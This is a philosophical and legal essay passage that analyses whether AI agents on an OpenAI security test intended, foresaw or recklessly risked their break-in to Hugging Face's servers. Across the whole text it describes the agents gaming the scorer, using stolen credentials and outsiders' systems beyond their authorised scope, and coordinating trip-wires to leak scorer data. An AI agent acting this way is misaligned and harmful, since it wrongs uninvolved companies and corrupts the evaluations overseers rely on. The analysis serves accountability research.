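The defence is weakest on proportionality. Suppose the courier from the earlier examples is carrying insulin to someone who will die without it. Most people would let him force the latch, even though breaking it is a means. The agents, by contrast, were trying to pass a test exercise. An honest score has some value because OpenAI uses such tests to judge what safeguards a model needs, but a pass obtained with stolen information would have made the measurement misleading and might have done OpenAI more harm than good. In August OpenAI called the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

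A defender might still say that the agents had no gentler option. There is some evidence for this, because 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed on their message board were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. But an agent could always give up and fail the exercise, and Walzer requires people to accept that kind of loss for the sake of outsiders. Being careful once inside Hugging Face's systems would count in the agents' favour under the duty to minimise harm, but it would not justify being there.

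Hugging Face's repair cost was a side effect, but the doctrine does not excuse that cost because it does not excuse the entry that led to it. Mangan's conditions must all hold, and the first requires the act that causes the harm to be good or at least neutral in itself. A driver who knocks over a fence while taking an injured child to hospital has a defence that a joyrider lacks, although neither wanted to hit the fence.

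### How finely can an intention be described?

A defender of the entry might try describing the agents' intention more narrowly. Jonathan Bennett made this move against the bomber example, as *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (McMahan 1994) explains. The terror bomber needs the civilians only to look dead until the government surrenders. If they hid in deep shelters and emerged unhurt after the war, his plan would still have worked. So perhaps he intends only that they appear dead, and their actual deaths are a side effect. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Delaney's *Two Cheers for “Closeness”* describes the general pattern, in which an apparently intended harm turns out to be an intended neutral effect and a foreseen harm that closely follows from it.

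Worryingly, the same argument also works for the intrusion. The agents needed Hugging Face's servers to run commands and return information, but they did not need the access to be unauthorised or the files to be private. Their plan would have worked just as well if the company had given them permission on 11 July. On this narrow reading, the agents intended only to run some commands and read some files, and everything objectionable about doing so was incidental.

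But the same argument would apply to a burglar who wants silver. He would be glad to get it without stealing, for example if the owner had left it to him in her will. If that showed he did not intend to steal, hardly any thief would intend to steal.

The philosopher Philippa Foot proposed that when a harm is close enough to what a person strictly intends, we should treat it as intended too. McMahan objects that this condemns acts that followers of Aquinas want to allow. Suppose someone's only defence against a murderous attacker is a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas would say that he intends to stop the attacker and merely foresees killing him. Yet burning a man to death is about as close to stopping him as killing civilians is to making them look dead, so if the terror bomber counts as intending to kill under Foot's rule, the defender seems to as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia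 of Philosophy reports that no clear solution has emerged.

This problem can be at least partly solved for the intrusion. The lack of permission was a fact about the entry itself, not a later result of it, like a death from an explosion. The *Model Penal Code* treats such facts as circumstances, which a person need only be aware of. A narrow description of what an agent intended can therefore leave out the lack of permission, but the question then becomes whether the agent knew about it. The narrow description does little to help an agent that knew.

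Closeness is a worse problem for an agent when people disagree about whether it can owe duties or deserve blame. McMahan explains the narrow reading in terms of the descriptions that move a person as he deliberates. A pilot can usually give a sensible answer when asked what he would count as success. An AI agent's written reasoning also contains descriptions, but if that text is not really deliberation, its wording cannot show that the agent intended to read files but not to trespass. Someone who doubts that agents deliberate therefore has no basis for the narrower description and has to judge intent by what the plan did and what it depended on.

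### Using people and merely harming them

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, distinguishes the terror bomber from the tactical bomber by whether the victims have a role in the plan. In direct agency, people come to harm at least partly through the agent's "deliberately involving them in something in order to further his purpose". Where nobody has such a role, or where the role contributes nothing to the harm, the agency is indirect. The terror bomber's agency is direct because he intends his explosion to hit the civilians, which is how they become useful to him. Quinn therefore doesn't need to settle whether the bomber strictly intends them to die. The tactical bomber has no use for the children, so his agency is indirect. Quinn's doctrine can permit harm through direct agency, but requires a stronger justification for it than for the same harm through indirect agency.

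His reason is that direct agency involves an offensive presumption that the victim is "available for one's purposes". That describes well how the agents used other people's property without the owners' agreement. They ran their own commands on Hugging Face's machines. Their base for the attack was a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the internet. They stored stolen credentials and attack tools in the account of a user of another service.

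Quinn's version also changes the verdict on the repair cost, because he says explicitly that the harm itself need not be useful. The agents deliberately used Hugging Face's systems, and the company had to rebuild machines as a result, so its costs come from direct agency even though they helped no agent to pass. The repair cost was the case that best fitted the side-effect view, but under Quinn's version it needs the stronger justification. Harm to bystanders, such as a Hugging Face user who spent an evening replacing an access token although no agent had touched her account, comes from indirect agency.

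One objection is that the definition covers too much. McMahan gives the example of summoning someone for jury service, which deliberately involves her in a trial and takes away some of her liberty, but seems acceptable. Quinn answers that direct agency makes an act worse only if the act would violate a right anyway. The intrusion meets this condition, because entering Hugging Face's production systems without permission would violate the company's rights whatever the purpose.

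McMahan thinks the restriction causes trouble elsewhere. If someone innocently asks a rich uncle to go out in a storm and close the car windows, and lightning strikes him against one-in-a-million odds, the request violated no right. The same request from a nephew who hopes to inherit violates no right either, because the uncle faces the same tiny risk, yet the nephew's hope seems to transform the morality of what he does. If so, intention can matter even where no other right is at stake. Reibetanz (1998) objects to Quinn's rationale on different grounds, arguing that people can perform some apparently permissible actions for the very reasons Quinn finds objectionable.

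Neither objection changes how the intrusion is classified, but the rationale is harder to apply to software. An investigator can tell from an agent's plan whose property it used. But presuming that others are available for one's purposes is an attitude towards them, and a sceptic will deny that the agents had any attitudes. The sceptic can accept that the agents used Hugging Face and did not merely harm it, but needs a different explanation of why that is worse. One possible explanation starts from the company's claim to decide who could use its machines. Anything that overrode that claim wronged the company, or at least gave it a complaint against whoever was responsible for the agents.

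### Permissible acts and blameworthy agents

Other philosophers doubt that intentions affect what a person may do. Judith Jarvis Thomson, whom McMahan quotes at length, imagines a pilot who asks whether he may bomb the facility beside the hospital and is told that it all depends on what he would be intending. "What a queer performance this would be!" she writes. She thinks the pilot should consider the target, the children and the state of the war, and has nothing to learn from examining his intentions. She also describes Alfred, who wants his sick wife to die and buys what he thinks is poison, but it is actually the only cure for her illness. Thomson thinks he may surely give it to her.

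Scanlon (2008), in *Moral Dimensions*, explains why people still naturally care about intentions. He separates whether an act is permissible from its meaning, which depends on the person's reasons and affects how others should judge and blame that person. Gibbard, in *Shoulds and Shouldn’ts*, illustrates this with a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture purely for the publicity. The tyrant does the right thing, but his reason for doing it reflects badly on him. Scanlon adds that people can choose only what to do and cannot simply choose what to see as a reason, so he concludes that permissibility must concern the act alone.

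McMahan replies that a conscientious pilot usually has no settled intention until he has worked out what he may do, so nobody is advising him to examine his intention first. A terror bomber who already has a plan can sensibly ask whether he may carry it out for the reason he has in mind. McMahan also argues that much of the force of Alfred's case comes from Alfred's false belief. A loving husband who reasonably mistook the cure for poison would raise the same puzzle, because an act can be permissible given the facts and impermissible given what the person believes. McMahan concedes that double effect had probably become a minority position by 2009, but he thinks its critics still need to explain what separates terrorism from a just war that kills civilians.

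Markoč (2016), in *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, agrees with Thomson and Scanlon that intentions never determine permissibility, but thinks their best-known arguments are flawed, including those about looking inward and choosing one's reasons. He argues instead that every attempt to show the opposite has failed. This is a respectable position, though less decisive than a direct proof.

Whether Thomson or McMahan is right, the agents' lack of ill will does not excuse the break-in. On Thomson's view, a harmless aim could not have made the entry permissible, because the relevant facts were that the servers belonged to an outsider who had not agreed to it and that very little depended on the score. On McMahan's view, a wrongful intention can make an otherwise permissible act wrong, but he notes that few people have ever believed that a good intention can make an act permissible if it would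 be wrong with a neutral one.

A harmless aim could still affect how much to blame the agents, if they can be blamed at all. A human intruder who acts without malice is somewhat less to blame. An agent without moral standing cannot be blamed, so the question of what it may do becomes a question about what its developers may build and run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises the similar questions of whether judgments about runaway trolleys should guide the programming of self-driving cars, and what a car owes to its passengers and to pedestrians. Engineers need to answer these questions whether or not the car intends anything.

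Intentions can still help predict future harm, a use that does not depend on moral standing. Markoč allows that a fact with no moral weight of its own can matter as a sign of something else, as a vicious character signals a risk of future harm. An agent that broke into Hugging Face because the servers looked useful could do the same to any company with something it needs, whereas one that broke in out of hostility might leave other companies alone. The absence of malice is therefore not especially reassuring about the risk of another intrusion.

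## The view that the intrusion was an intended means

When a person takes a step because it leads to something he wants, he normally intends the step as well as the goal. English courts have applied this rule even where the goal was admirable. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) cites a 1960 case in which a man bribed a mayor in an attempt to expose corruption. The court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official, although he wanted only to expose corruption. On this view, the July agents likewise intended to enter Hugging Face's servers, whether or not they had anything against the company, because they entered in order to get past the scorer.

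Applying the rule to software requires a way to distinguish the results an agent acted to bring about from side effects. Computer scientists have proposed several methods but have not agreed on one. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes agreeing on a definition of intention as an open problem, and notes that Shoham and Leyton-Brown, in a well-known book on multi-agent systems, called the attempt to write one "the road to hell". But some of the main proposals rely on the same fairly simple test.

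### Would the agent do it anyway?

An agent intended a result if the result was a reason for its act. To test this, we can imagine that the result would have happened whatever the agent did. If some other act would then have suited the agent at least as well, the result was a reason for the act. If the agent would still have preferred the same act, the result was a side effect.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and knows that the fire will destroy Alice's car. Bob would leave the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay anyway, so he intends the payout. He would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy it. The test also identifies intended steps that an agent does not value for themselves. Ward and colleagues describe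 a robot that has to fetch coffee, which involves getting beans, working the espresso machine and resisting anyone who tries to switch it off. The robot cares only about the coffee, but it intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if they were already in the machine.

This example applies the test to a break-in, using invented numbers. An agent values a pass at 1 and a fail at 0. An honest attempt at its exercise passes with probability 0.02, so it is worth 0.02. The agent could instead break into a company's servers, which yields the scorer's code half the time. It passes with probability 0.38 if it gets the code and 0.02 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.20. The effort of breaking in lowers the value by 0.05, to 0.15. That is still more than the honest attempt is worth, so the agent breaks in. The company may then have to pay for repairs, to which the agent is indifferent.

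| What happens whatever the agent does | Value of the honest attempt | Value of breaking in | Does the agent intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is certain in advance | 0.02 | 0.15 | |
| The agent passes | 1.00 | 0.95 | Yes, as its end |
| The agent has the code | 0.38 | 0.33 | Yes, as a means |
| The agent has access to the servers | 0.20 | 0.15 | Yes, as a means |
| The company pays for repairs | 0.02 | 0.15 | No |

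If the agent already had the code, it would do better to save itself the effort of breaking in. (The "honest" attempt is then honest only in that the agent stays out of the servers.) The same is true of access, assuming that all the effort goes into getting in and none into searching. The repair bill is a side effect because it makes no difference to the agent's choice. That would be true even if the agent disliked causing the bill, because a bill that was coming anyway would give the agent no reason to stay out.

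### Making the test exact

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) turns the test into a definition. It describes an agent by a triple (Pr, K, **u**). K is the set of situations the agent thinks it might be in, where a situation includes the background facts and the rules for what causes what. Pr is the probability the agent gives to each situation. The utility function **u** scores every complete way things could turn out by how much the agent values it. The paper assumes that the agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of **u** weighted by Pr.

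Let *a* be the act and O the outcome in question. REF(*a*) is the reference set, the alternatives with which one compares *a*. The agent intends to affect O by doing *a* if there is a set of outcomes O′, including O, such that (in slightly simplified notation):

EU(*a*) ≤ the highest EU(*a*′, with O′ fixed as *a* would make it), for *a*′ in REF(*a*)

The left side is the act's expected utility (EU). The right side is the expected utility of the best alternative if everything in O′ turned out as it would under *a*. O′ must also be minimal, meaning the inequality fails for every smaller set inside it.

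In the invented example, *a* is breaking in, *a*′ is the honest attempt, and O′ contains only whether the agent has the code. The left side is 0.15. The right side is 0.20 rather than 0.38 because breaking in would have produced the code only half the time, and the honest attempt gets the code in exactly those cases. The inequality holds, so the agent intends to affect whether it has the code.

The definition uses sets because people can have more than one sufficient reason. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine Louis, who wants Rufus and Sibella dead and plants a bomb at the table where they are having lunch. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and if Sibella were going to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. Testing each death separately would therefore lead to the absurd conclusion that he intended neither. If both were going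 to die anyway, he would have no reason to plant the bomb, so he intends both deaths. This could matter for the July agents, because METR found that some of them risked their own exercise to help others. An agent might have broken in both to pass its own exercise and to help everyone else pass, and either reason might have been enough.

The minimality requirement excludes side effects. The code and the repair bill together satisfy the inequality, but so does the code alone, so the bill does not count as intended.

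Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define which result the agent intends. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, she did not intend the death. The definition therefore requires that the agent think the result possible and that no other possible result of the same kind have a higher expected utility.

They are less sure about long shots. It sounds odd to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win $5 million, and they suggest "hopes" instead. Ashton takes the opposite view for criminal law and holds that an assassin who hits his target from a distance at which he would probably miss still intended to kill. For break-ins Ashton's view seems better, because otherwise a burglar could avoid intending to steal by choosing houses that probably contained nothing worth taking.

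### Intending a result only where one can cause it

Ward and colleagues keep the test but object to the rule about the best result. Their example is a recommendation program that gets a reward when a user watches to the end. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which counts as watching. If this is the program's best outcome, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the program intends the user to "watch" by falling asleep, which it cannot cause, and does not intend the watching that it does cause.

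Their solution is to tie intention to particular settings, where a setting, *e*, fixes all the chance factors. A policy, π, is the agent's rule for what to do given what it observes, and π̂ is an alternative policy from the reference set. U is the agent's total utility and E its expected value. Y is a set of outcome variables that includes O, the one in question, and W lists, for each variable in Y, the settings in which one holds it fixed. The agent intentionally causes the outcome of O in setting *e* if *e* is one of the settings listed for O and:

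E(U under π) ≤ E(U under π̂, with Y fixed as π would make it in the settings W)

Again, it must be impossible to remove anything from Y or W without breaking the inequality.

Suppose the invented example has just two settings, one in which the servers hold the code and one in which they do not. Giving the agent the code only in the first setting is enough to raise the honest attempt to 0.20, so the agent intentionally obtains the code there. In the second setting, the agent ends up without the code whatever it does, and this outcome is not intentional. It still broke in to get the code, because it chose its policy before it knew what the servers held.

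Both the settings and their probabilities come from the agent's own beliefs about the world. The July agents were wrong about the scorer, but they could still have intended to get past it. Ashton reaches the same conclusion about a man who puts a bomb on a plane without knowing that the police have sold him a dud. The bomb has no chance of exploding, but intent depends on the man's own estimate of that chance, which is above zero.

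Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its own model of the world. They also prove that the outcome must lie on a causal path from the decision to something the agent values. In the example, access to the servers lies on such a path because it leads to the code, which leads to a pass. The repair bill follows from the decision but leads to nothing the agent values.

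### Entry and permission

The lack of permission is not on the path either, for a different reason. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part, whatever the agents did. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent cannot intentionally cause something that would be the same under every policy available to it. The agents therefore intended to enter, but did not intend the entry to be unauthorised.

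This result depends on treating entry and permission as separate variables. With a single variable for "unauthorised entry", an agent would count as intending unauthorised entry. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner face the same difficulty in a case where someone can divert a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it will hit a man and stop before it kills five others. If the model has one variable for the trolley hitting the man and another for his death, the person who diverts it intends the hit but not the death. If the model has only a variable for the death, and the death stops the trolley, the person intends the death. They accept that intention depends on the model, and think the single variable is appropriate if the person cannot even imagine the trolley hitting the man without killing him.

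This is the problem of closeness again, and the mathematics does not solve it. But for the intrusion, there is a good reason to keep the variables separate, because it was up to the owner whether to give permission.

*Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) argues that a person can intend one thing without intending another that he knows to be equivalent to it. A logic that ignores this would count too many foreseen side effects as intended. This gives a reason to reject the argument that an agent must have intended unauthorised entry if it intended to enter and knew it had no permission.

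None of this excuses an agent that knew the servers' owner had not agreed to the intrusion. Ashton quotes a 1989 draft criminal code from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales. Under the draft, a person acts intentionally with respect to a circumstance "when he hopes or knows that it exists or will exist", which is close to the *Model Penal Code*'s rule. An agent that entered the servers as a means, with that knowledge, would meet the highest grade for both conduct and circumstance, if the grades apply to agents at all.

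An agent that mistook the servers for part of its exercise, however, would intend to enter those machines without intending to enter an outsider's. Ward and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a nephew driving to his uncle's house to murder him loses control of the car through nerves and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. The nephew did not intend to kill the pedestrian, or to kill his uncle in that way, because he did not know who the pedestrian was.

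### Ashton's legal definitions

The guaranteed-outcome test classes every side effect as unintended, even when the agent is certain it will follow. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) gives the example of a plane owner who puts a bomb on his plane to collect the insurance. He values the payout at 100, the alternative of an afternoon's shopping at 1, and the deaths of the people on board at *k*, a negative number. Bombing the plane is worth 100 + *k*. If everyone on board were going to die anyway, shopping would be worth 1 + *k*, and he would still prefer the bomb, so under the test he does not intend the deaths. English law can still treat him as a murderer, because a jury may infer intention if death was virtually certain and he realised it.

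Ashton builds definitions from the law. An agent directly intends a result by doing an act if it could have done something else, can observe or infer the result, foresees that the act can cause the result, and aims at the result. It also directly intends any result that its act causes and that is necessary for something else it directly intends. This rule about means covers entry to the servers, and applying it doesn't require calculating utilities.

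An agent obliquely intends a result if it directly intends some other result and regards the first as almost certain to follow, either given the act or if the act achieves its purpose. The second alternative covers cases like one of Ashton's examples, in which a bomb has a 1.5 per cent chance of going off. The passengers will probably survive, but they will die if the owner gets what he wants. Without this rule, a bomber could avoid intending the deaths by choosing an unreliable bomb.

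In the formal version, "almost certain" means above a threshold C, which lies between 0 and 1. To extend the invented example, suppose the company detects and has to repair 95 per cent of the break-ins in which an intruder reaches the code, and 25 per cent of the others. Half of all break-ins reach the code, so the overall chance of a repair bill is 60 per cent. If C is 0.9, a bill is almost certain given a break-in that succeeds in reaching the code, but not given a break-in alone. An agent that knew these figures would obliquely intend the bill. It would not cause the bill knowingly under the *Model Penal Code*, because the conduct itself must be practically certain to have the result. An agent that had never considered the possibility of detection would not obliquely intend the bill, because the definition uses the agent's own probabilities.

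An agent can still be blameworthy when its grade of intent is low. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blameworthiness separately, by how much more likely the act made the outcome than an alternative would have. They reduce the figure if the alternative would have been more burdensome for the agent. In the example, breaking in raises the chance of a repair bill from nothing to 60 per cent. The honest attempt takes less effort, so there is no reduction and the degree of blameworthiness is 0.60. They also allow the calculation to use the probability that the agent ought to have had, as with a doctor who was too lazy to read the warnings about a drug. Whether blame makes sense for software is a separate dispute.

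One of Ashton's clauses is too broad. He counts a result as the agent's aim, even if the agent did not want it, when the agent could have done something that it foresaw as less likely to cause that result. An honest attempt is less likely to leave the company with a repair bill, so under this clause any agent that foresaw a possible bill would directly intend it. The plane's owner would also directly intend the deaths, although Ashton treats them as obliquely intended. He defends the clause as a description of what courts do. If someone aims a gun he knows is loaded at another person's head and fires, nobody needs further evidence of his aim. The clause is a reasonable rule of evidence for such cases, but as a definition it erases the difference between means and side effects.

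Ashton also defines ulterior intent, which concerns future acts. An agent has ulterior intent if it foresees a situation in which it would intend a result and is already committed to acting if that situation arises. Some of the July agents acted in a way that fits this definition well. METR reports that these agents set up automated trip-wires to go off when they submitted their exercise. The trip-wires sent information about the scorer back to the other agents after the submitting agent had stopped running.

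A trained model with a fixed policy is in a sense committed to everything it would ever do, so we risk finding ulterior intent everywhere. Ashton notes that such a system might be committing a crime from the day of its release, which he compares to the "pre-crime" of *Minority Report*. Requiring foresight limits that risk. An agent that started its exercise with no thought of Hugging Face had no ulterior intent to enter the company's servers, even if it was already disposed to enter them once it found the credentials.

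### Which alternatives count?

All these results depend on what the act is compared with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with someone who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both to earn the money and to impress her when the job is compared with not working, but only to impress her when it is compared with another job that also pays $1,000, because he would have had the money either way.

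The same trick can exclude a break-in from what an agent intended. Suppose we compare an agent's attack on Hugging Face only with an attack on another company that is less likely to hold the code. The agent would get into an outsider's servers in either case, so the break-in would not count as part of what it intended. Limiting the comparison to options the agent actually considered does not fix this, because an agent that weighed only one break-in against another would then not intend to break in at all.

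Adding every possible alternative does not solve the problem. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a philanthropist who can support either five schools and four clinics or two schools and five clinics. He values each school and clinic at 1, and either programme costs him 1 to run, so he prefers the first. If the five schools were certain anyway, he would switch to the second and have five of each. The definition therefore implies that he intended to support only schools when the second programme is included as an alternative. If doing nothing is the only alternative, it implies that he intended to support both, which is clearly the better answer.

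Leaving out an alternative can also distort the result. The table above assumed that searching the servers took no effort. Suppose instead that 0.02 of the 0.05 goes into searching. If the only alternative is an honest attempt, free access doesn't help the agent, because an honest attempt involves no searching. The honest attempt is still worth 0.02, and access counts as unintended. If the agent could also search servers that were already open to it, that option would be worth 0.18, which is more than 0.15, and access would count as intended.

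Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest comparing an act with the default, which is often doing nothing, or with what people would expect or consider the moral choice. For the July agents, that means stopping or making an honest attempt, since they were instructed to use only the specified flaw. If the break-in is compared with those alternatives and with the option of using existing access, it counts as intended. But choosing the alternatives requires a judgement about what the agents should have done, which the mathematics does not supply.

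### Habitual and confused agents

The test so far requires knowing what an agent believes and values. Ward and colleagues also give a version that uses only behaviour, in which the tester holds an outcome fixed in the agent's environment and checks whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two versions give the same answer under two conditions. First, the agent must be "robustly optimal", meaning that it adopts the best policy for its aims after any change to its environment. Second, it must choose its original policy over the alternative only when the original is strictly better. Otherwise, an indifferent agent might keep its original policy and seem not to care about the outcome.

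The proof has two directions. If an optimal agent switches to the other policy when given the code, that policy must be at least as good for it once it has the code, as the definition requires. Conversely, if having the code makes the other policy better, an optimal agent must switch. The condition about indifference covers ties.

The July agents did not act optimally in the real world, because they misunderstood the scorer. It would have passed those that already had a correct flag, but they broke in anyway. Applied naively, the behavioural test would imply that they did not intend to pass. But they did not know that a pass was guaranteed, and a guarantee shows what an agent is aiming for only if the agent believes it.

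Habit causes a different problem. Ward and colleagues discuss software that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin in front of the player instead, the software ignored it and carried on to the end. So getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for what it did, although its designers had trained it to get coins. Software trained with coins in many places did change course to get them.

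An agent that had learned to break into servers whenever it was stuck might behave like the first player and continue the break-in even after being handed the code. The test would then show that the code was not its reason for breaking in, which seems right. But the agent might still have intended to get in, because access might have become its goal, just as reaching the end of the level had for the player.

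Antony Duff's test of failure, which Ashton and Franklin consider for agents without a model of the world, is a partial check. An agent that got into the servers to find information would have failed if it found none, and might then give up. METR reports that activity against Hugging Face fell sharply by 12 July, and attributes this partly to the lack of anything useful for tricking the scorer. This is some evidence that the agents weren't acting purely out of habit. But many runs had also ended by then, including those of all the main coordinators METR identified, so activity might have fallen anyway.

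Changing what an agent believes about an outcome can also change other things that affect its behaviour. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues think GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the prompt named C-4, or the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

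Even an irrelevant sentence can change which action a model chooses. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment that interrupted models' reasoning at 240 points and added a sentence before making them choose an action. A neutral sentence that named no action changed the preferred choice in 9.6 per cent of cases. If an agent stops attacking a server after reading that it already has the code, it may have stopped because of that information, but occasionally any added sentence would have had the same effect.

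## The view that the agents were reckless

An agent can intend to break into a company's servers without caring how much the break-in harms the company. On the fourth view, this lack of care is the most important fact about the July agents. They put an outsider at risk for the sake of a test score, which makes them reckless whatever else they intended. A reader of Schneier's blog, commenting on a possible prosecution of OpenAI, thought the intrusion "looks more like recklessness" than intent. That description may also fit the agents.

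### The parts of the test

Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person is reckless if they are aware of a substantial and unjustified risk and consciously disregard it, and if doing so is a gross departure from law-abiding conduct. Awareness and disregard are facts about the individual, but Ashton points out that whether the risk was acceptable is judged by an external standard, so the person's own belief that it was acceptable is no defence.

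An agent is aware of a risk only if its processing represents the risk when it acts, in a form that could affect its choice. The clearest sign would be a line in its reasoning such as "this might take the site down", provided the reasoning reflects what drives the agent. Being able to recognise the risk if asked isn't enough. A driver, for example, may agree that bald tyres are dangerous and still set off without thinking about his own.

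*SEAM* (2026) measured this gap in agents that carry out requests on websites, where a fact about a person could make confirming the request harmful. The researchers also showed the models the same pages and asked whether to proceed or stop. The models answered "stop" in 29 to 45 per cent of harmful tasks when the fact was in the record in front of them, but in only 2 to 14 per cent when it had appeared several screens earlier, in an email. Models that reasoned before acting connected the facts and confirmed anyway, which looks like recklessness, while those that didn't reason first read the facts without connecting them, which is closer to negligence.

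The Code gives no figure for a "substantial" risk. Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains a provision modelled on the Code, admits that nobody can define the relevant risks precisely. For an AI agent, a natural starting point is its own estimate of how likely and how serious the harm is. Some July agents made such estimates. METR describes how agent 49903 considered tampering with the scoring process. It put the risk to its own exercise at perhaps more than 20 per cent and the chance that tampering would help at less than 5 per cent, and decided against it. An agent that can estimate the risk to its own exercise could presumably also estimate the risk to a company's servers.

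Whether a risk is justifiable depends on its purpose. The Hawaii commentary quotes the Code's reporter, who wrote that taking even a substantial risk need not be reckless if it serves a proper purpose. His example is a surgeon, who may attempt a very dangerous operation if the patient has no better chance. A passing score is a poor reason to put a company's production systems at risk, even if an agent values the score highly.

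Conscious disregard requires more than awareness, because someone who notices a risk and takes adequate precautions has not disregarded it. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) gives the example of a person who knowingly drives with shoddy brakes. For an AI agent to show conscious disregard, information about the risk would have to be available to it when it chose, and have too little effect on the choice. One July agent noted that the attack was outside its intended scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agent clearly disregarded a limit, but this is weaker evidence that it disregarded a risk of damage, since it could have recognised the limit without considering what damage the attack might do.

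### Whose standard of conduct?

Whether the agents' conduct was a gross departure depends almost entirely on the standard chosen. According to METR, 533 agents were active on the message board during the attack, and over 90 per cent quickly joined in. If the typical agent sets the standard, joining was normal and the few agents that stayed out departed from it.

Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, gives a good reason to reject a standard based on average behavior. In law, the reasonable person would not text while driving, even though the average person occasionally may. Rane proposes expecting at least as much of a model as we expect of a reasonable human in the same line of work. For ExploitGym, that would be a professional security tester. Testers work within a scope that the system's owner has agreed to, and one who came across another company's credentials online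 should not use them. The July agents' conduct was a gross departure from that standard.

The Code's phrase "in the actor's situation" might still allow for some differences between an agent and a human tester. The agents had no supervisor to ask, and some saw no way to report what they had found, but neither fact prevented them from stopping.

Under *AUDITA* (2026), a method for auditing harm caused by groups of agents, an auditor checks whether an agent broke its specification and whether it fell short of what a "reasonable agent" would do. The July agents clearly broke their instructions. Somebody would have to decide what a reasonable agent would do, and the practice of human professionals is the easiest place to start.

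### Insufficient concern for others

The law professors Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan think that all criminal fault is recklessness. Their chapter *The Essence of Culpability* (2012) argues that people are at fault when their acts show insufficient concern for other people's legally protected interests. Simons explains in *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?* that they would replace the whole list of crimes with one rule. A person may put others at risk only if the interests he is trying to advance outweigh the risk, after allowing for the chance that he will fail to advance them. The rule uses his own estimates of the risks.

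Purpose and knowledge then become special cases of recklessness. Someone who acts knowingly accepts a risk of nearly 100 per cent, and someone who acts in order to hurt people has a reason that cannot justify any risk. Simons gives the extreme example of a man called Franklin, who walks through a crowd only because he hopes somebody will bump into him and get hurt. Franklin is culpable because he has no decent reason for taking even this tiny risk.

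The theory fits an agent whose objective gives outsiders little or no weight. In the previous section's invented example, breaking in was worth 0.13 more to the agent than an honest attempt, and left the company with a repair bill 60 per cent of the time. If the bill harms the company ten times as much as a pass benefits the agent, the expected harm is 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the agent gives the company's losses a weight of *w*, where 1 means they count as much as its own, it breaks in only if 6*w* is less than 0.13, so *w* must be below about 0.02. We can't tell from this choice whether the agent cares slightly or not at all, but either way it cares too little.

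Malice would be a negative weight. If *w* were −0.01, the expected damage would add 0.06 to the value of an attack. The agent would then break in even if it were sure to pass without doing so, because the attack would be worth 0.95 + 0.06 = 1.01 and staying out would be worth 1.00. An indifferent agent in the same position would stay out to save effort. So indifference is easier to manage than malice in one respect, because an indifferent agent stops being dangerous when it has nothing to gain from an attack.

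Recklessness is not always less blameworthy than intent. *Reluctant Wrongdoing, Intentional Wrongdoing*, by the legal scholar Gregory Antill, compares people who kill an abusive partner as a last resort with Derek Chauvin, the police officer who killed George Floyd by kneeling on his neck. The first group kill on purpose, while the jury convicted Chauvin without finding that he meant to kill. Antill argues that the reluctant killer may show more concern for life, because she would have taken another way out even if it required some sacrifice. He calls this an "avoidance commitment" and thinks that callous people lack it. Many July agents had tried to solve their exercises honestly, which looks a little like an avoidance commitment, but those that attacked Hugging Face did so rather than accept failure.

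Some legal drafters also treat extreme indifference as worse than ordinary recklessness. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Recommendations for Chapter 2 of the Revised Criminal Code* includes an aggravated grade for reckless conduct that is an extreme departure from reasonable care.

### Agents that never considered the victim

An agent might represent Hugging Face only as a set of addresses, tokens and files, and not as a company that could be harmed. It would then be unaware of the risk, and so at most negligent.

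English law once treated such cases as recklessness if the risk was obvious. That changed in 2003, when the House of Lords cleared two boys, aged 11 and 12, who had set fire to newspapers behind a shop and caused about £1 million of damage. The boys said they had not thought about the fire spreading. As Ashton notes, a person in the UK no longer counts as reckless for creating a risk without realising it.

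Alexander and Ferzan would not punish inadvertence. On their theory, a driver who speeds round a blind bend is not culpable if he confidently believes he can stop in time. Simons thinks this demands too much awareness, because people can be to blame for not paying attention. His objection is especially strong for AI agents. If training never gave outsiders any weight, an agent might have no reason to represent them, so the more indifferent an agent was, the stronger its defence against a charge of recklessness would be.

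Negligence covers this case, but only if there is some sense in which the agent ought to have noticed the risk. The questions in *SEAM* suggest a practical check. Investigators could show the same model what the agent had seen and ask whether anyone outside the task might come to harm. If it answers correctly, the agent had the ability to notice and did not use it. If it can't, the fault lies more with whoever gave it such powerful tools. (An agent that suspects the truth and avoids checking is a different case.)

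### Small risks taken by hundreds of agents

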